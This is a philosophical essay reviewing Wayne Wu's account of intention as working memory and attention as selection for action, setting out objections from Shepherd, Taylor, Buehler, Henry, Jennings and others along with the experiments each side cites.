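In *Movements of the Mind. Post 3*, Wu introduces the idea with a thought experiment. An evil neuroscientist has a device that can disrupt a person's brain very precisely. Just as someone asks an agent why she is doing what she is doing, the neuroscientist removes her intention, and she can only answer, "Um, what am I doing?" In the *Précis*, Wu asks which mental state we should erase if we wanted an agent to forget what she was doing while she did it. He suggests her intention. Without it, she might carry on briefly from momentum, but she would have lost track of her action, much as people walk into a room and can't remember what they came for.

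The thought experiment makes it plausible that an intention does some of what a memory does, but it is less clear that an intention *is* a memory. A skeptic might say that the agent also has a separate belief about what she intends, and that she uses this belief to answer questions. On this view, erasing only the belief could leave her baffled while her intention kept guiding her hands. Wu thinks instead that people answer by drawing directly on the intention, without observing themselves. The thought experiment fits both views.

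Wu took the link to memory from *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They proposed that when a person decides to carry out a plan, she keeps it in a quick-access "working memory" while she executes it, and that the unfinished parts of the plan are what we call her intentions. Psychologists now use "working memory" for a system that briefly holds and manipulates a small amount of information. In Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's model, a *central executive* directs attention, and separate stores hold information such as words or images. Wu suggests that forming a plan sets the central executive, and that the stores then take in information about relevant targets as the agent comes across them.

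An intention can therefore become more specific during an action, which Wu calls *practical fine-tuning*. A person making tea might at first intend to use a clean mug, but no particular one. Then she sees a blue mug on the shelf, recognizes it as clean, and intends to use *that* mug. Wu treats this as a short piece of practical reasoning, from a general intention and a perception to a more specific intention. Something similar happens in experiments on working memory. The experimenter tells participants that the target will be a color, and their intention stays general until they see a red sample and intend to look for red.

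Fine-tuning lets an intention represent things the agent hadn't seen when she formed it. The tea maker had not yet seen the blue mug when she decided to make tea, so her intention couldn't have represented it. By the time she reaches for the mug, her intention represents it, and reaching for that particular mug is a controlled feature of her action. But an intention doesn't have to *be* working memory for this to happen. A causal theorist could accept that intentions become more specific over time and leave psychologists to find out where the brain stores them.

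### What Shepherd and Taylor dispute

Wu thinks that working memory also reveals how strongly an intention operates. In a 2001 experiment that Shepherd describes, participants heard a different stream of speech in each ear and had to repeat one aloud, while the other included their own name. People with high working memory capacity noticed their names much less often than people with low capacity. In a 2007 experiment, participants had to repeat one stream and also listen for their names in the other, and the high-capacity group noticed their names much more often than the low-capacity group. Wu reasons that both groups had the same instructions, so their intentions had the same content. He attributes the difference to a further dimension of intention, which he calls *activeness*.

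Shepherd doubts that such a dimension exists. He says the same instructions don't guarantee the same intentions, since experts often intend subtly different things from other people. The groups might also have differed in motivation, skill at attending, or general ability to manage information. He adds that people seem able to change how active they are by putting in more effort or planning to concentrate.

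Across the two experiments, whether high-capacity participants were better or worse at hearing their names depended on what they were trying to do. Working memory capacity therefore seems to affect how well people carry out their intentions, but that doesn't make it a dimension of the intention. A strong person and a weak person can both intend to lift a suitcase, and we don't explain the stronger one's success by saying that her intention was more active.

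Shepherd also thinks Wu overestimates how unified working memory is. The philosopher Javier Gomez-Lavin argued in 2024 that many mechanisms realize working memory. Wu could accept this and say that many mechanisms realize intention too. He would then have to draw conclusions about intention from experiments more carefully, since a result about one mechanism might not hold for the others.

Taylor objects to the more specific claim that psychology has discovered intention to be the central executive. He points out that people have long-lasting intentions, such as an intention to read some Victorian novels next year. Working memory can't store all of these, since on a common estimate it holds only three or four items. The central executive might have a large store of its own, but Taylor knows of no such proposal in the research. Long-term memory could easily hold them, but then at least some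 intentions are in neither working memory nor the central executive.

Wu's best reply is probably to limit his claim to intentions that the agent is acting on or about to act on. The book already describes such an intention as an *active* memory, and Miller, Galanter and Pribram spoke of transferring a plan *into* working memory. The plan to read Victorian novels could stay in long-term memory until the person picks up *Middlemarch*. This is a natural picture, but it means that "intention" covers two rather different states and that Wu's theory is about only one of them. The more general idea that intention is a kind of memory covers both better. Carruthers notes that cognitive neuroscientists often study intentions under the name "prospective memory", meaning memory for things one means to do later.

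Taylor also complains that psychologists don't understand the central executive well enough for it to explain intention. He quotes Baddeley's remark that it is "the most important but least understood component of working memory". If the central executive is just whatever directs attention to relevant things, then saying that intention *is* the central executive mostly repeats that intentions direct attention. Taylor acknowledges that Wu hints in the book that a narrow set of tasks might define the central executive. That would make it easier to test, although psychologists would still need to find out how it does those tasks.

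The model is also changing. Allen, Baddeley and Hitch, in *Awareness as the heart of working memory*, now describe one of its components as an "awareness buffer", which binds information from different sources. If intentions depend on that component, Wu may find it harder to hold that an agent could have them without consciousness.

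## Is selecting something to respond to it the same as attending to it?

On Wu's account, an intention biases which target guides a response, and attention is the subject's taking up of that target. The word "attention" already had an everyday meaning before Wu used it, and psychologists study attention in the laboratory, so we can test his claim against cases where someone seems to attend without responding, or to respond without attending.

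According to Wu's 2011 definition, a subject's attention to an item at a time is her selecting it so as to solve the Many-Many Problem she faces at that time. The item can be an object, a property or a place. The definition has two halves:

- *Sufficiency*: if a subject selects something for action, she attends to it.
- *Necessity*: if a subject attends to something, she selects it for action.

Wu's main positive argument is for sufficiency, which is also the weaker claim he offered in 2025. He mostly defends necessity by answering counterexamples.

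### James and the experimenter's instructions

William James began his description of attention by saying that everyone knows what it is. Karl Groos, by contrast, complained in 1896 that "What is attention?" had no generally recognized answer, as Wu notes in his entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. James called attention the mind's "taking possession", in clear and vivid form, of one of several possible objects or trains of thought. Wu reads this description as a report of how people ordinarily experience attention, not as James's considered theory. Wu keeps its idea that the mind selects a target in order to deal with it.

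Wu argued in 2014 that psychologists already apply the same idea in their experiments, where they treat selecting a target for a task as attending to it. He calls this principle the *empirical sufficient condition*, and three standard tasks illustrate it.

In *dichotic listening*, the task Cherry used in 1953 and the one used in the working-memory experiments, people repeat the speech they hear in one ear. To do this, a listener must select those words from everything she hears. If she repeats them correctly, the experimenter concludes that she attended to that ear.

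In *spatial cueing*, which Posner developed in the 1970s, a participant keeps her eyes on a central point while a cue, such as an arrow, indicates where a target is likely to appear. The cue might be right on 80 percent of trials. Compared with an uninformative cue, a correct cue improves her performance and an incorrect one worsens it. She has to select the cued place to monitor it, and then select the target to report it.

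In *visual search*, a participant might look for a red E among red Fs and green Es, and press a button when she finds it. The more of these distractors there are, the longer she takes. But a single green E among red Es "pops out", and extra distractors hardly slow her down. In both cases, psychologists treat her correct response as evidence that she attended to the target.

In each case, the experimenter gets someone to attend by giving her something to do with the target. If a participant is bored or misunderstands the instructions, she may not select what the task requires, and then the experimenter can't use her results to study attention. Wu adds that researchers have adapted spatial cueing for bees, and that we credit bees with attention because they can respond selectively to a place.

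Denis Buehler, a philosopher at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, thinks this argument proves too little. In *Seeing Circles* (2022), he points out that psychologists design these tasks carefully so that people will have to attend. They can rely on the tasks without believing that *every* selection for a task is attention. Similarly, a researcher can study laughter by showing people a comedy that reliably makes them laugh, without believing that everyone who watches a comedy laughs. Buehler also questions the step from experimental tasks to action in general, since in everyday action no experimenter has made sure that the agent attends.

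The experiments show that selecting something for a task is a very good sign of attention in the cases psychologists have chosen to study. But I think Buehler is right that these experiments don't commit psychologists to a principle that holds in every case.

In *Unity in the Scientific Study of Intellectual Attention*, Mark Fortney discusses attention to things a person remembers or thinks about, and proposes a narrower principle that stays closer to experimental practice. In one of his examples, participants read words aloud from slides and have to think of the previous word and say it whenever a black dot appears. Fortney thinks psychologists count this as attending to the word only if the participant treats the task as *primary*, meaning that she gives it all or most of the mental resources that would help her do it. Using information for a secondary task wouldn't be enough.

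Fortney's restriction fits laboratory experiments well, since experimenters want participants to take the task seriously. But people do many things while concentrating on something else, such as steering around a puddle during a conversation. If only primary tasks guarantee attention, Wu can no longer use the sufficient condition to show that every action involves attention.

### When something grabs attention

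Necessity faces a problem with *attentional capture*, in which something draws a person's attention whether or not she wants it to. Buehler describes a soccer player walking up to take a penalty. The referee's whistle distracts him for a split second before he focuses on the penalty again. He attended to the whistle, but he doesn't seem to have done anything with it.

Wu anticipated such cases in 2011, observing that capture typically leads to action, if only a brief one. A person who hears a bang may turn toward it, or just assess whether it matters to what she is doing. In the harder cases there is no intentional response, as when someone can't take her eyes off a beautiful stranger or a tune pops into her head. Wu replied that these still involve *unintentional* behavior. Her eyes follow the stranger, or her memory of the tune brings about an experience of hearing it.

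Wu supports this with a thought experiment about a creature aware of three equally salient objects. A fourth appears. If the creature has no capacity for attention, it now simply represents four objects instead of three. Suppose we add that new objects briefly look brighter to it. Wu thinks this still isn't attention, just as pressing on your eyeball to make one object blurry wouldn't be attending to it. He concludes that selection counts as attention only if it is *for* something, and proposes that it is for action.

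The thought experiment makes it plausible that brightening an object isn't enough for attention, but it doesn't show that a response has to follow every time. Attention might exist *in order to* guide action but sometimes fail to, much as a smoke alarm exists to warn people even when nobody is home. Wu considers a similar view, that the object only has to be available for action. He rejects it because all four objects might be available to the creature, so availability wouldn't explain why it attends to one of them.

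Buehler (2018), in *A dilemma for 'selection-for-action'*, argues that Wu can't solve the problem by finding a response in every case. He describes someone watching traffic when a bright advertisement flashes in the night sky. Without moving her eyes, she attends to the advertisement for an instant and then returns to the traffic. Buehler goes through the responses Wu has suggested:

- She might turn toward the advertisement or think about it. But people can attend without moving, and something can catch a person's eye without her thinking about it. Spiders show captured attention too, and they probably don't have thoughts like ours.
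- She might keep the image in mind. But she could also forget it immediately.
- The advertisement might become conscious. But Wu himself accepts that people can attend to things they don't experience.

Buehler also appeals to research on capture. Psychologists distinguish a system that directs attention according to a person's goals, which takes about 300 milliseconds, from one that reacts to sudden or conspicuous things within 100 to 120 milliseconds. People typically can't suppress the faster reaction even when they know it will interfere with what they are doing, so it looks more like a reflex than an action. This is a problem for Wu, who needs capture to involve a path through behavioral space and says that reflexes don't take one. He could reply that the reaction isn't a *pure* reflex because the advertisement was available to guide other responses, but he would still have to identify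 the response it did guide.

Buehler argues that if Wu counts any mental change that the advertisement produces as a response, the account would include far too much. It would count as attention when an unattended sound makes someone anxious, when the changing pattern of light on her eyes helps her keep her balance as she walks, or when something she sees out of the corner of her eye ends up in long-term memory. So Wu faces a dilemma, because a demanding notion of response excludes real cases of capture, and a permissive one includes cases where nobody attends.

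This is a strong objection to the 2011 definition, which needs a single notion of response that makes selection for response both necessary and sufficient for attention. It is much weaker against the claim that such selection is sufficient. If Wu no longer has to find a response in every case of attentional capture, he has no reason to count anxiety or the storing of a memory as one. He can use a demanding notion of response and allow that some attention isn't for action. But he can then no longer say what attention *is*, only that one kind of selection guarantees it.

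### Responding without seeming to attend

Critics have also tried to refute sufficiency with everyday actions that need little thought. Wu quotes an example from Sebastian Watzl, who has his own theory of attention. You come home and switch on the light in a familiar room. You select the switch as the target of your movement, but the action may be so automatic that you don't focus your attention on it.

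Wu agrees that you don't *focus* on it. But your hand doesn't move at random, so something you see or remember must be guiding it to the right place. If you are the one seeing or remembering, Wu asks, why isn't this automatic visual or memory-based attention? He calls attention *automatic* when the subject doesn't intend it. In his post on the second chapter of *Movements of the Mind*, he gives a similar answer about someone at a gala who takes a glass of wine from a passing waiter mid-conversation.

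In Cat Saint-Croix's example, you are climbing stairs. You see the distance between one step and the next and use it to place your foot. We know this because people often stumble when the distance varies slightly. But you are almost never conscious of doing so, and certainly not as precisely as your foot requires. Saint-Croix concludes that you have selected the distance for action without attending to it. Wu objects that her argument assumes people are always conscious, at least to some degree, of what they attend to. He rejects that assumption and again says the attention is automatic.

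Taylor's *Against Unifying Accounts of Attention* (2015) raises a problem about background beliefs. When you reach for the light switch, for example, you presumably believe that the floor will hold you. Taylor suggests that many such beliefs are involved in anything a person does, and that the person ignores them entirely. If these beliefs count as selected, Wu has to say that the person attends to all of them.

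Wu denies that the agent has selected these beliefs at all, rather than appealing to automatic attention here. They are *accessible* to her, but she doesn't access them unless, say, someone asks why she acted as she did. This seems right about your belief that the floor will hold you, which doesn't guide where you move your hand. It is less clear what Wu should say about your belief that this switch works the ceiling light and the one beside it works the fan. That belief helps determine which switch you press, even if you don't think about it. If it guides your action, Wu probably has to say that you attend to it automatically, which is the sort of result Taylor finds implausible.

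### Is automatic attention a way to avoid refutation?

Eye movements give us good independent reason to believe in automatic attention. People make one to three rapid eye movements a second, which Wu estimates at 61,000 to 184,000 in a waking day. They intend very few of these and notice hardly any, but the movements are not random. In a study of people searching X-rays, which Wu describes in the same post, those with no medical training looked at conspicuous but unimportant features, while an expert radiologist's eyes went to the abnormality. The radiologist intended to look for abnormalities, but she didn't plan each eye movement.

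Wu infers that people are poor judges of whether they are attending automatically. So when a philosopher says that you obviously don't attend to the light switch, we should ask how she could know. He puts the burden on his critics to show that automatic attention is absent.

This is a fair reply to anyone who relies only on introspection. But if people can't tell whether they are attending automatically, introspection can't show that they are. The eye movements show that people often attend without noticing, but not that you attended to this switch on this occasion.

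Wu tries to settle the question neutrally by using the textbook definition of attention as selecting a target for further processing. On that definition, you do attend to the switch. But light receptors in the eye also select certain wavelengths for further processing, and Wu says in his own encyclopedia entry that this isn't attention, which is a reason not to take the definition literally. He could add that the *subject* must do the selecting. But then the definition would no longer be neutral, because his critics could ask for a different condition, such as that the subject focus on the target.

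The thesis is also hard to refute because Wu has two replies to any proposed counterexample. If a part of the agent does the selecting, he can say that she hasn't selected anything, and if she does it herself, he can say that she attends automatically. A footnote deals similarly with *implicit learning*, in which people pick up patterns without trying to. Some researchers say that this doesn't draw on attentional resources, but Wu suggests that it may involve a kind of automatic attention that depends less on them. It is hard to see what evidence could show that attention is absent if neither a person's reports nor her indifference to distraction can.

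The claim can be tested, though, because psychologists can measure attention without asking whether someone selected a target for action. One way is to measure how well people perceive things in different places, since they perceive better where they attend. Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019), in *No one knows what attention is*, review experiments in which people prepared to reach for one of several places while keeping their eyes still. Participants could tell visual details apart better at the place they were about to reach for than elsewhere. The benefit also depended on the type of movement. Preparing to grasp something made it easier to notice an object of an unusual size, while preparing to point made it easier to notice one in an unusual place.

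These results are good evidence for Wu, because they show that preparing an action brings a standard effect of attention with it. But participants in experiments know what they are supposed to reach for, so a test of Watzl's example would have to measure perception around a light switch while someone reaches for it out of habit. If people perceived things no better there than elsewhere, that would count against Wu, unless he denied that automatic attention has to improve perception. If he did deny it, his claim would start to look more like a decision about how to use the word "attention" than a discovery.

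Wu might not mind that much. He recommends the sufficient condition to philosophers as a *starting point* because it connects ordinary experience with experiments and brain research. A proposal like that can succeed by being useful, but in that case Watzl and Saint-Croix aren't making a factual mistake when they prefer a narrower use of the word "attention".

### The attentional blink

The most detailed dispute about sufficiency concerns an experiment. In a standard test of the *attentional blink*, people watch characters flash by at about ten per second and report two targets. If the second target comes 200 to 600 milliseconds after the first, they usually miss it. If they ignore the first target, the problem mostly disappears. The usual explanation is that attention is still occupied with the first target when the second arrives.

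Joo, Shin and Chong (2009) asked whether people could judge the average size of a group of circles during the blink. The first target was a digit in a stream of capital letters. The second was a display of two groups of circles, one on the left and one on the right, and participants had to say which group had the larger average size. Buehler reports that each display lasted 59 milliseconds, with a 12-millisecond gap after it. The circles came one, three, four, seven or ten positions after the digit, or about 70 to 710 milliseconds later. Several of these delays fall within the period when people usually miss the second target.

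Participants showed no blink, and the delay made no difference. They judged the circles correctly 69.0 percent of the time when they had to report both targets and 68.9 percent when they only had to judge the circles, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Joo and colleagues concluded that the information needed to compute average size remains available "even in the absence of focused attention". In a control experiment under the same conditions, people did miss ordinary targets that appeared in a single place.

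Buehler takes this as evidence that people can select something for a task without attending to it, since the participants used the sizes of the circles to make their judgment while the digit was taking up their attention. He says his main point doesn't depend on whether this interpretation is correct, because researchers who run such experiments treat this kind of selection as possible. If they do, cognitive science isn't committed to Wu's sufficient condition.

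Buehler cites brain recordings as evidence against the possibility that a little attention still reached the circles. When someone selects a target on one side of a display, electrodes at the back of the head usually pick up a small difference between the two sides of the brain, called the *N2pc*. Researchers widely treat it as a sign that the person has selected the target with attention. In a 2006 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, participants first compared two digits and then reported which side of a colored square had a gap in it. When they had to do both tasks, the N2pc for the square disappeared completely. Buehler infers that the blink prevents people from attending to the second target, and probably to the circles too.

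He acknowledges gaps in this argument. As far as he knew in 2022, nobody had recorded the N2pc while people judged Joo's circles. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also found that the signal disappeared completely only when the digit task was demanding enough, and Joo's participants had a different first task.

Wu gives two replies. First, he argues that Buehler has confused the absence of *focused* attention with the absence of attention. Psychologists distinguish focused attention, which is directed at particular objects such as letters or faces, from *distributed* attention, which is directed at features of a whole group, such as its average size. Joo and colleagues themselves say that people judge average size best in "a distributed attention mode". On Wu's reading, the experiment shows that the attentional blink disrupts focused attention but not distributed attention.

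Wu's second reply is that a missing N2pc doesn't show that attention is missing. The signal is a difference between the two sides of the brain, so researchers can detect it only if the display has something to select on one side and not the other. The standard version of the experiment presents everything in the center, so it can't produce an N2pc even for a target that participants report correctly. If attention required an N2pc, nobody in those experiments would be attending, and the attentional blink couldn't be a lapse in attention.

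I think the second reply rules out treating the N2pc as a general test for attention. It also suggests that the recording Buehler wants might not settle much. Joo's participants had to compare circles on both sides, so they might show little difference between the two sides of the brain even if they attended to all the circles.

The first reply is less conclusive. Wu is right that Joo and colleagues don't say that attention was entirely absent. But according to Wu, researchers in this area identify distributed attention by whether someone selects a feature of a group to perform a task. If that is the only reason for saying that participants attended to the circles, he is assuming the sufficient condition instead of supporting it. Buehler quotes the same paper's statement that judgments of average size are immune to "depleted attentional resources". Joo and colleagues appear to use "attention"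 both for a limited resource, which the digit used up, and for a way of taking in a scene, which it didn't. Their experiment therefore doesn't refute Wu, but it is also poor evidence that psychologists share one conception of attention.

A better test would be to have people make two judgments about groups at once. If judging the average size of some circles made it harder to judge the average color of some squares, that would be a reason, independent of Wu's principle, to say that both judgments draw on distributed attention.

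### Does "attention" name one thing?

Some psychologists would say that this dispute can't be settled because the word "attention" doesn't refer to any one thing. Britt Anderson has argued since 2011 that attention is not a "thing". Anderson's *Stop Paying Attention to Attention* (2021) says that psychologists who treat it as one wrongly think they have an explanation, and miss the chance to look for the real causes.

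Hommel and colleagues make the most detailed case. They object first that psychologists use "attention" for too many abilities, including ignoring misleading information, searching for a target, doing several tasks at once, combining the features of an object and staying alert for something that may happen. One set of brain processes is very unlikely to be responsible for all of these. They also object that researchers use the word both for what they want to explain and for what is supposed to explain it. If our only evidence that someone attended to a target is that she noticed it, we can't explain why she noticed it by saying that she attended to it.

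Their third complaint is that the concept separates attention from processes that may not be distinct from it. Neuroscientists have debated for decades whether the posterior parietal cortex, a region toward the back of the brain, directs attention or represents what an animal intends to do. It seems to be involved in both. Hommel and colleagues think the debate has failed because the distinction is bad. They recommend that psychologists stop using "attention" as a name for any particular system and study how animals select what matters for behavior.

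Wu (2024), in *We know what attention is!*, agrees that the theory has a problem, because the things scientists commonly say about attention lead to contradictions when combined. But he thinks the experiments contain a single conception of attention, that a subject attends to a target when she selects it for a task, so anyone who accepts the standard experiments as ways of studying attention has already accepted it. In the encyclopedia entry, he turns this conception into a formula with four variables: a subject attends, in some way, to a target, in order to make some response. Listening to a voice to repeat it and searching one's memory to answer a question are different kinds of attention because they have different values for these variables.

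The formula helps with the complaint about circular explanations, because it describes what a person does without specifying which processes enable her to do it. Wu illustrates the difference with a car, which needs gas to run but isn't gas. Similarly, attention may depend on a limited resource or a brain mechanism without being identical to it. In a 2025 commentary, he responds to the vision scientist Ruth Rosenholtz, who reports in an abstract for the Vision Sciences Society's *Attention* symposium that she banned the word "attention" in her laboratory for a year. Wu agrees that researchers should often ban it as a name for a mechanism. He thinks the real crisis is that they keep proposing different mechanisms and calling each of them attention.

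Wu and his critics disagree less on this point than the titles of their papers suggest. Hommel and colleagues want to study how animals select things that matter for behavior, and Wu calls much the same selection "attention". They disagree mainly about whether using the word does more harm than good.

However, Wu's formula doesn't cover everything on their list. For example, a person's visual system combines an object's color and shape for her, and Wu says this makes attention possible but isn't itself attention. He can therefore unify the field only by leaving out some of what psychologists have studied as attention.

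The formula also unifies the remaining cases only by function. Many different mechanisms could enable a creature to select a target and respond to it, and what we learn about one may not be true of the others. Wu accepts this in the case of bees, which have no neocortex, the part of the brain where scientists have mostly looked for attention in primates. If a bee can attend with such a different brain, then we learn very little about how a creature attends by finding that it does.

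## What makes the selection the agent's own?

When a bee picks out a place to fly to, Wu says that the bee, rather than some part of its brain, attends to the place. He needs the distinction because parts of animals constantly select things, as when two reflexes compete for the same leg. Yet parts of the agent also seem to do much of the selecting when she reaches for something. So Wu has to explain how a subsystem's selection can count as the agent's own without requiring her to perform an extra act of selection first.

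### The component that measures the glass

The main argument here is the reductio about the woman whose intention doesn't specify the width of the glass she reaches for. Wu supposes that a component, C, registers the width without her. The argument then runs as follows:

1. C selects the width, and this neither constitutes nor suffices for her selecting it.
2. C's selection guides her fingers.
3. So something other than her own perceiving guides her grasp.
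4. But she grasps the glass as she does in light of how she perceives it.
5. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

A critic can reject step 4 for details this fine, but the argument has a gap even if she accepts it. The agent might perceive the glass, its position and its rough size, while C supplies the exact width. Her perceiving would then guide her grasp without guiding every detail of it, and steps 3 and 4 would no longer conflict.

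A driver on an icy road sees a deer and brakes hard. Her car's anti-lock system detects that the wheels are slipping and rapidly releases and reapplies the brakes. She stops the car in response to the deer, and she probably has more control than she would without the system. But she doesn't detect the slipping of each wheel, and nobody would say that she attends to it. Wu says in a footnote that if C were "insulated" from the agent, she would no longer be in control and so would no longer be acting. That is plausible, but the anti-lock system isn't insulated from the driver, since it operates only when she presses the pedal and helps her do what she is trying to do.

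Wu concludes, in part, that the agent attends to the width if C's selecting stands in "the right relation" to hers. As examples of this relation, he suggests that C's selecting could constitute hers or suffice for hers. The argument supports only the much weaker claim that C is not insulated from her.

It wouldn't be enough for Wu to reply that C is a part of the woman, whereas the brakes are a part of the car, because her spinal cord is a part of her too and he doesn't want its selections to be hers. A better reply would appeal to her intention. In another footnote, Wu draws on David Milner and Melvyn Goodale's model of vision, in which one pathway in the brain mainly serves thought and another programs accurate movement. He suggests that an intention influences the first pathway, which in turn influences the detailed processing in the second. If so, C measures the glass because she intends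 to pick it up. Her intention plays no such part in a knee jerk, so C does differ from her spinal cord.

That relation may be enough to make the reach hers, but it doesn't show that she attends to the width, since C could serve her intention in the way that the brakes serve the driver's. Wu's argument therefore gives stronger support to the claim that she acts than to the claim that she attends.

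### Henry's dilemma

Aaron Henry raises the problem by asking what kind of behavior the agent's selecting would be. He reads Wu as dividing all behavior into actions and reflexes. If selecting is an action, the regress begins. If it is a reflex, the agent doesn't do the selecting, because a person's reflexes, such as a leg jerk, are generally not things she does.

Henry expected Wu to answer that selecting is neither an action nor a reflex, because it is a component of an action and not a separate piece of behavior. Robyn Waller, commenting on the paper, added that it could be many other things. For example, an intention is a state of the whole person, but it is neither of the two. Henry agreed that this answer stops the regress, but most of his paper concerns a problem that the answer leaves unsolved.

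People sometimes attend to something on purpose, as when a concert listener decides to follow the oboe. Her attending then seems to be an action, and on Wu's view every action needs an input that guides a response. In the 2011 paper, Wu says the input is her perception of the thing she attends to and the response is a change in that perception. In this case, the oboe comes to stand out from the other instruments. In 2004, Marisa Carrasco and colleagues found a visual effect of this kind, in which attending to an object increased its apparent contrast.

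Henry has two objections. The first is that people can attend to something for its own sake, whereas Wu's listener selects the oboe in order to make it more prominent. When Wu joined the discussion, he denied that people can do this. He couldn't see what attending on purpose would be without some result, such as moving one's eyes, committing something to memory or sharpening a perception, and he doubted that anyone could learn to do it. Henry accepted that they might just have different intuitions.

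His other objection draws on evidence for the biased competition model. Certain visual neurons respond strongly to one stimulus and weakly to another. When both stimuli fall in the region such a neuron covers, its response is in between. But if the animal has to act on one of them, the neuron responds almost as if the other weren't there. Henry takes attention to be the result of this competition, so a changed perception is part of attention, whereas on Wu's account of the listener, attention comes first and causes the change.

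Wu replied that selecting one object over another may be a different effect from sharpening how it looks, and that the first could guide the second. The model doesn't settle this, because it describes how neurons respond without specifying which of those responses is the person's attention. Wu acknowledged this by calling the question partly one of "nomenclature". He also agreed with Henry on the more important point, that attention isn't a spotlight that picks things out. The person's *intention* resolves the competition, and attention is the perceptual state that ends up guiding her response.

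This is a change from the 2011 paper, where Wu identified attention primarily with a process and called it "an action or activity". A wolf chasing its prey could also be in a single lasting state of attention, but that state depended on the process, much as a person's health depends on what goes on in her body. In the discussion with Henry, Wu treated the state as primary. He said he regretted the phrase "selection for action" because, strictly speaking, attention is selection for a *response*, which is only one part of an action.

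The change makes his answer to the regress much clearer. If the woman's seeing the glass guides her hand, then her seeing it is her attention, and seeing isn't something she has to perform. But in the same discussion, Sebastian Watzl said he found it confusing to describe such a state as the subject's *selecting* something when she isn't doing anything, actively or passively. Wu granted that the phrase suggests a process, and said that his theory might not match ordinary talk about attention.

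So in intentional action, the agent's intention does most of what "selecting" suggests. Henry was sympathetic to this move but noted that it can seem like "pushing the bump to another corner of the carpet". Wu still has to explain what makes the intention's influence on the agent's perception something *she* does.

Henry's own solution is to give up the claim that attention guides every action. When the listener follows the oboe, her intention shapes how she hears it, and her hearing it that way is her attending to it, so she needs no earlier attention to guide her. This makes deliberate attending an exception to Wu's theory of action, but a fairly minor one, because it doesn't affect the conditional claim that Wu defended in 2025.

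Wu made a more damaging concession near the end of the discussion. Henry described models in which attention automatically goes to the most conspicuous place in a scene, so that a person whose attention is captured could not have attended to anything else. Wu said that if the person really had no alternative, he would call the shift a reflex. He suspected that such cases are rare, because the brain is noisy and people's goals affect what captures their attention. But any such cases would be attention without the kind of selection that his 2011 definition requires.

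### Attention as something the subject does

Jennings would start with the subject instead. In her review of *Attention*, she suggests that attention may just be a type of action, which she calls "active selection". On this proposal, a selection counts as attention because the subject carries it out, whether or not it serves any further action.

Jennings thinks Wu overlooked this option because of how he set up the book. He lists three approaches to defining attention, based on its function, its mechanism or what it is like to attend. None of them treats the subject as the source of attention, and the question of what that source is isn't on his list of questions. Wu does say that attention belongs to the subject and not to her parts, but he finds this "not very informative" and looks for another way to pick out attention. Jennings is surprised that he doesn't take this idea further, since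 he relies on the subject to distinguish actions from reflexes.

If she is right, both halves of Wu's definition lose some of their support. Attention would require action only in the trivial sense that attending is itself an action. And a psychologist could accept that people attend to whatever they select in an experiment without accepting that they attend to whatever guides them in everyday life. Perhaps experimental tasks require the *subject* to select something, while some everyday actions rely on selection that the subject doesn't perform.

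Wu replies in the book that the inputs to an action must be psychological states, and that a subject is whatever has such states. Jennings's complaint that he equates the psychological with the subject-level also bears on component C. If every psychological state in a person counts as hers, then C's registering the width is hers as long as it is psychological, and Wu doesn't need the reductio. But if some psychological states belong only to her parts, then calling C's registering psychological doesn't settle whether it is hers.

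Jennings treats attending as an action, but she avoids Henry's regress by denying that every action requires attention. In her comments on Henry's paper, she distinguished *pure actions*, which nobody could mistake for a reflex, from *component actions*, which include a movement that could also occur as a reflex. Raising an arm is a component action, since a gust of wind could lift the same arm. She counts attending as a pure action and holds that only component actions need attention to guide them.

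Henry replied that Wu can't accept this, because it leaves open what makes a pure action an action. Wu distinguishes actions from reflexes by the Selection Problems they solve, and Jennings's pure actions wouldn't need to solve one. Wu also declined the suggestion. The suggestion would help most if Jennings could explain independently what it is for a subject to do something. She describes attention as a subject-directed process of prioritizing mental or neural events, but says in the review that her account of the subject's role is far from complete. Until someone completes it, saying that "the subject does it" mostly restates what needs explaining.

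### Guidance by the central executive

Buehler offers the kind of explanation Jennings asks for, though he doesn't present it as a reply to her. His *Guidance of Visual Attention* starts from Frankfurt's question of how processes that an individual guides differ from processes that merely occur in her. A macaque searching a bush for raspberries guides his attention from place to place. But if something bright suddenly appears at the edge of his view, his attention shifts without his guidance.

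An answer has to explain when guidance belongs to the whole individual. Buehler thinks this requires separating the individual's states from those of her subsystems, and separating the individual's states that guide what she does from those that merely influence it. When someone picks up an apple, for instance, her motor system represents how far each finger should bend. Buehler says these representations belong only to her motor system, so they can't be what makes the movement hers. This is close to the case of the glass, but Buehler concludes, contrary to Wu, that the agent can guide her hand even though she doesn't register every detail that shapes its path.

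Buehler argues that an individual monkey or human guides her attention when her *central executive*, a part of Baddeley and Hitch's model of working memory, controls it. Buehler identifies this system by three functions: switching between tasks, keeping relevant information in memory, and suppressing distractions. When the macaque begins his search, the central executive activates a stored image of a berry. His visual system gives higher priority to places that resemble the image, and his attention moves to the place with the highest priority. If he finds no berry there, his attention moves to the place with the next highest priority.

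Buehler supports each part of this with experiments. People who searched a display just after a different task did worse only if they had less than 200 milliseconds to switch. People searched more slowly while remembering the locations of four squares, and distractors drew their attention more often while they did arithmetic. Searching therefore seems to use all three functions.

Another experiment helps distinguish guiding a search from merely influencing it. Participants memorized a color and then searched a display for something else, but the memorized color still drew their attention. Christian Olivers and Martin Eimer found that this effect doubled when participants couldn't predict whether the search or the memory test would come first, so had to keep both tasks ready. Buehler infers that a memory guides a search when the central executive gives it resources as the goal, and that otherwise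 it only interferes. The experiment shows that a memory has more influence when a person is prepared to use it, but it doesn't directly show that this extra influence makes the search her own.

Peter Fazekas objected that individual shifts of attention aren't guided at all, because attention always goes to the place with the highest priority, whether or not the target is there. He compared this to a mountain guide who finds out whether she has climbed the right peak only when she reaches the top. Buehler answered that the guide is working in fog with a drawing of the peak and keeps going until she finds that peak. This reply is a good defense of the claim that the macaque guides his search and a weaker defense of the claim that he guides each shift, though Buehler may not need the second claim to explain what the macaque is doing.

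Mark Fortney raised the same worry that Taylor raised about Wu's theory of intention. Baddeley described the central executive as almost "a homunculus", a little man in the head who does whatever the rest of the model can't explain. Buehler replied that psychologists have since divided its work into separate functions that they can test and model one at a time. This is progress, but Watzl still suspected that the executive doesn't explain guidance. He suggested that the individual guides what she does because many of her states and abilities work together in pursuit of her goal, perhaps without any central structure to coordinate them.

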